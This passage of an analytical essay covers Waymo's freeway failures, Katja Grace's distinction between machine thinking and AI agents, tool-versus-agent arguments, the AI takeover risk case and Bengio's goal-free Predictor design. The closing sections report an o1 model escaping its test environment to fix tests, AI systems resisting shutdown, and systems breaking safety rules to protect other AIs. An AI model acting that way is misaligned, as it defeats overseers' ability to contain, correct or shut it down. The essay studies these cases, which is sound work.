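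The failures that got Waymo into trouble in November 2026 resemble Autor's two examples. Three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It had already made changes after similar incidents in May. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

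Autor's comparison to a train on invisible tracks no longer fits, because these cars carry passengers through ordinary city traffic half a million times a week without a driver on board. The cars of 2014 also handed over control in unexpected situations, while these cars kept going. Handling more situations by themselves gives them more chances to make mistakes.

People haven't left the system either. Remote staff can step in when a car has a problem, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the service is highly automated but not autonomous. The 2023 survey questions are about "unaided machines". Waymo's rides show that a company can run a taxi service without drivers, but they don't strictly show unaided machines doing a taxi driver's job. How far the rides fall short of that depends on how often the staff step in and what they do.

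California will lift its restrictions once Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo could improve the cars' perception, or road crews could send every closure to the cars electronically or put transmitters on the cones, so that the cars would have less to recognize. Either solution would count in a forecast of when driverless cars will return to the freeway, but someone using that date to measure progress in AI would need to know which one Waymo had used.

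## Cognitive labor with and without an agent

Unlike a toaster, a driverless car chooses actions in the world. Grace's 2020 post doesn't discuss this difference, but some of her other writing does, most directly the essay *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, published on 25 April 2026. In it, she assumes that machines will think and asks whether the thinking will belong to something with its own aims.

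### Cheap thinking and new agents

Grace sees two changes arriving together: a great deal of new cognitive labor, and a great many new agents.

Until recently, useful cognitive labor came almost entirely from human brains, which are slow to multiply and expensive to hire. People increased the supply of thinking by having more children and by inventing concepts and tools that help each brain do more. But a larger population also needs more thinking done, and someone still has to use the tools. AI can add thinking without adding people, and Grace compares it to the shift from gathering wild plants to farming them.

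Automating cognitive labor can also change who controls it. Everyone is born with one brain's worth. The head of a large company may indirectly control a million times as much, but most people keep some of their own, if only because it is hard to sell it all. They use it to follow politics, bargain and look after their interests. Grace worries that this will get harder when far more cognitive labor is directed against them.

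For illustration, suppose people keep a quarter of all human thinking for their own affairs, and AI then adds 99 times as much thinking as all humans do. If a few companies control all of the new supply, the share people keep for themselves falls from 25% to 0.25%, even though nobody thinks any less than before. The smaller share matters in bargaining or political advertising, where one side's thinking competes with the other's, but it hardly matters in cooking dinner. People can also rent machine thought themselves, and it is getting cheaper, so the outcome depends on how much each party buys.

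Grace uses "guy" as a gender-neutral word for an agent, someone with goals who acts on them. Human cognitive labor always comes with a guy, but machines can supply it "in a non-guy format". Her examples are tools that effectively think but probably have no agenda, don't understand the world richly enough to act in it, and can't act independently. A system might have only some of these limits. For example, a chatbot can know a lot about the world without acting in it, and a driverless car acts in traffic without knowing much about anything else.

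Having a child used to be the only way to create a new agent that mattered strategically. Grace counts dogs as agents too, but says they command too little cognitive labor to change much. She expects the number of AI agents to explode because they will be trivially easy to create and useful for all kinds of things. They will also be stranger than any agents that came before them. New humans have a lot in common with existing ones, but nobody understands very well how advanced AI systems work, what they value, or what they would do if people couldn't stop them.

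Grace thinks that any one of these changes would be a big deal but probably not an extinction risk. Plentiful cognitive labor seems "actively great" to her, and unequal control of it seems bad but not fatal. She thinks the danger comes from the combination, because most of the new labor could end up controlled by new agents whose values don't favor a long and flourishing human future. She offers this as an opinion and argues for it only briefly. Her judgment about the new agents is the least obvious, since many powerful agents with unknown values already sound dangerous. Presumably she means that they would be no more threatening than dogs if they controlled as little cognitive labor as dogs do.

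### From automation to catastrophe

Grace's distinction suggests a short argument about risk, though she doesn't set it out in this form:

1. Machines can supply cognitive labor without being agents.
2. The standard argument that AI could cause a catastrophe needs goal-directed systems.
3. So a forecast that machines will take over cognitive labor is not yet a forecast of that catastrophe.

The second premise follows from the standard argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, as *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reconstructs it. The argument consists of three claims. First, superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, meaning that their behavior is organized around bringing about some outcome. Second, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, such systems would be able to take control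 of the future, either quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources. The last two claims apply only to systems with goals.

The conclusion covers only this one danger. Automation could still cause serious harm without an artificial agent, for instance by giving its owners unequal control of cognitive labor. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, warns that a handful of giant companies could absorb much of social and economic life into their AI systems, and thinks many such risks would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted. He also points out that someone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to help. A capable tool that followed instructions would remove that obstacle.

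The first premise is plainly true of some existing systems, such as translation programs. It is harder to say whether people will keep using machine thought without agents once agents are available and work better.

### The pressure to build agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that advanced AI could be built as a tool, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent can calculate in the same way which action would best serve some aim, but the tool then shows the result to a person to consider, while the agent carries the action out. Because only the last step differs, turning one into the other may not take much work.

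Grace noted the main drawback of tools in December 2014, while leading a LessWrong reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Tools keep a human in every process that pursues a goal. If humans are slow and scarce compared with AI, there may be strong pressure to automate the human's decisions too, which means using agents.

The writer Gwern develops this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* with the help of Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person's share of the original time is a, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, then

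overall speed-up = 1 / (a + (1 − a)/s).

However large s gets, the overall speedup stays below 1/a. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can at most double the speed. If the overseer accounts for a tenth of the delay, the limit is a tenfold speedup. Removing the overseer yields a larger speedup as the software gets faster.

The person may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting mistakes by the human on the other side, including misclicks.

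Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what data to learn from, how long to compute and what to look up. An agent could always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which parts of a sentence a translation program should process most. A program can make such choices without trying to change the world. The examples are good evidence that choosing improves performance, but much weaker evidence that the best systems will have the sort of goals the catastrophe argument depends on.

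Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that a tool AI might recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan that uses the resources they control, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to use it as an agent, though the person could still refuse.

According to Grace's 2022 essay, a non-agentic system might do almost all the same thinking as an agent, but somebody would have to look at the objective, decide what to do about it and ask the system for each piece. Goal-directedness automates this high-level strategizing.

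That makes strategizing another kind of cognitive labor, which limits the argument about forecasts. A prediction that machines will translate documents or draw charts implies nothing about agents. But the 2023 survey's "high-level machine intelligence" covers every task, including working out what to do. A forecast of that milestone is close to a forecast of agents, though it leaves open whether their goals would be bad.

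### How much agency pays

The same 2022 essay gives reasons to doubt that the pressure will lead to the most strongly goal-directed systems. Grace places goal-directed systems on a rough spectrum. It starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat with a better algorithm, then one that also controls the windows. It extends much further, to a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

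Utility maximization is at the far end. A utility maximizer always does whatever scores highest on a fixed measure of outcomes, given its beliefs. The standard argument relies on maximizers, because almost any resource helps at least a little with almost any aim. No physical system can be a perfect maximizer, because the calculations are intractable. Grace calls anything short of a perfect maximizer, including humans, a pseudo-agent.

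Grace is most interested in "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to reach it or changing themselves to pursue it more consistently. Her example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". The robot would look purposeful to anyone watching, but it can't search for strange new ways to tidy the house.

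Buyers may prefer AI systems that are not strong maximizers. If strong maximizers are hard to direct without disaster, they will also cause smaller unwelcome surprises, which customers will notice. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. Grace concedes that customers will probably still choose more agency than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

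She also thinks the fair comparison is between an agent and a person with equally good tools. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic may do better at buying groceries than someone who has to get out a calculator. For a large financial decision, the few seconds it takes to get out the calculator make no difference. So agents might take over fast work that needs constant reactions, while people with tools keep doing large one-off tasks such as advanced science.

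Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, divides decisions similarly. He expects general AI to take the form of many services, including one that develops new services, with agents as one type of product among others. Missile guidance and financial trading reward speed, so people will hand those decisions to machines. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent. A system that could make them well could just as well suggest good options for people to choose from.

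This is a good answer to Gwern as long as the rest of the work stays slow. A week of human deliberation adds about 0.2% to a plan that takes ten years to carry out. If machines could carry out the plan in a week, the same deliberation would double the total time. Drexler himself says there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended. He also thinks people will probably build general-purpose agents unless someone actively prevents it.

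Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think an AI system can be dangerous without maximizing utility. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. They agree that such a system could be safe if the objective is to drive a car somewhere. But if nobody on Earth can currently achieve the objective, a system that reliably achieves it has to find new and strange routes almost by definition, and most such routes include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder to achieve. For example, an election is harder to win once the other side has a powerful AI placing its advertisements.

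Their argument is strongest for objectives that require a discovery. Other objectives are out of reach mainly because the ordinary work would take too long, and faster thinking can help with those without any strange plans. Claude's rewrite of Bun, for instance, was a familiar kind of programming work done unusually fast. Preventing all diseases, another of their examples, probably can't be done that way.

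Jenner and Treutlein also apply their argument to a person and an advisory AI working together. The pair has a goal even if the AI has none, and the person may carry out a plan without understanding its side effects. If they are right, building AI that isn't an agent reduces the danger less than the first premise suggests.

### Designing AI without goals

Some researchers want to build AI that thinks without being an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but doesn't act to bring them about. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to it). Their design aims for high intelligence without goals.

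*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. Software first relabels the training text to separate "someone claimed x" from x itself. A person's statement that they want power then becomes evidence about that person, which should make the model less likely to imitate it. Next, training teaches a Predictor to estimate how probable statements are, given the data. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it creates no incentive to influence the outcome.

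Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds it if the increase is above a threshold. In a hypothetical example, the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system stays silent and 0.2% if it answers. Answering roughly doubles the odds, an increase of about 0.69 on the method's logarithmic scale, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer.

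Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so. The paper gives requirements for the relabeling software but no finished algorithm, and the proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues make a good case that prediction and goals can be separated in principle. It is still unknown whether a system built this way could compete with ordinary models.

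A Predictor without goals can still become part of an agent if a user asks it how to achieve some goal, acts on the answer, feeds the results back in and asks again, as Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper. The 2026 design also allows for agents, but puts the agency in separate code that people can inspect. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agentic program proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences.

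Aguirre would instead limit the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable, but none has all three properties. He admits that pushing hard on one tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He therefore wants governments to cap computing power and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, with exemptions for systems shown to be weak, narrow or passive. He clearly doesn't expect the market alone to keep AI a tool.

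### The agents of 2026

One scenario in Grace's 2022 essay can now be compared with events. In that scenario, most demand is for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into text or a picture and don't try to bring about an outcome in the world. A few systems are at least as agentic as humans, but they make up a small part of the economy.

GPT has since moved out of that category. GPT-6 Astra took Epoch AI's October test as an agent, and Claude Fable 5 worked as an agent when it completed 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Waymo's cars, which give more than half a million rides a week, are agents too. Grace wrote in April 2026 that people were "scrambling" to turn AI into agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says the commercial reason is that users want them.

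So demand has shifted from what the scenario described. It is less clear how far, because these figures measure ability and use, not agents' share of the market. The two kinds of system have also become less distinct, because a typical AI agent is built around a language model that still turns one text into another. Software around the model carries out the action it proposes, returns the result and prompts it for the next action, much like the loop that Bengio and colleagues described. A company that buys an agent is therefore also buying a system that transforms inputs.

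These examples give less evidence about agents having goals of their own, because users set the objective and the agents work out only the steps. An engineer decided that Bun should move to another language, and a passenger decides where a Waymo goes.

Some unexpected behavior also fits this description. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. That shows initiative and could be dangerous, but the model was still working on its assignment. Bengio and colleagues cite cases of AI systems resisting shutdown when their objectives were incomplete. Those cases are ambiguous, because the systems may have resisted only to finish their tasks.

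"Peer preservation" is harder to explain as service to the user. AI systems have violated safety rules to protect other AI systems, which doesn't seem to help with any goal a user had set. *AI Safety* suggests that the models may be imitating drives they picked up from human writing. If so, neither the user nor the developer chose the aim, and in that sense it is the system's own. It might still be only a habit of acting loyally in situations like those people have written about. Researchers could test this by blocking the obvious way to protect the other system and seeing whether the agent looks for another, which a weak pseudo-agent would not do.
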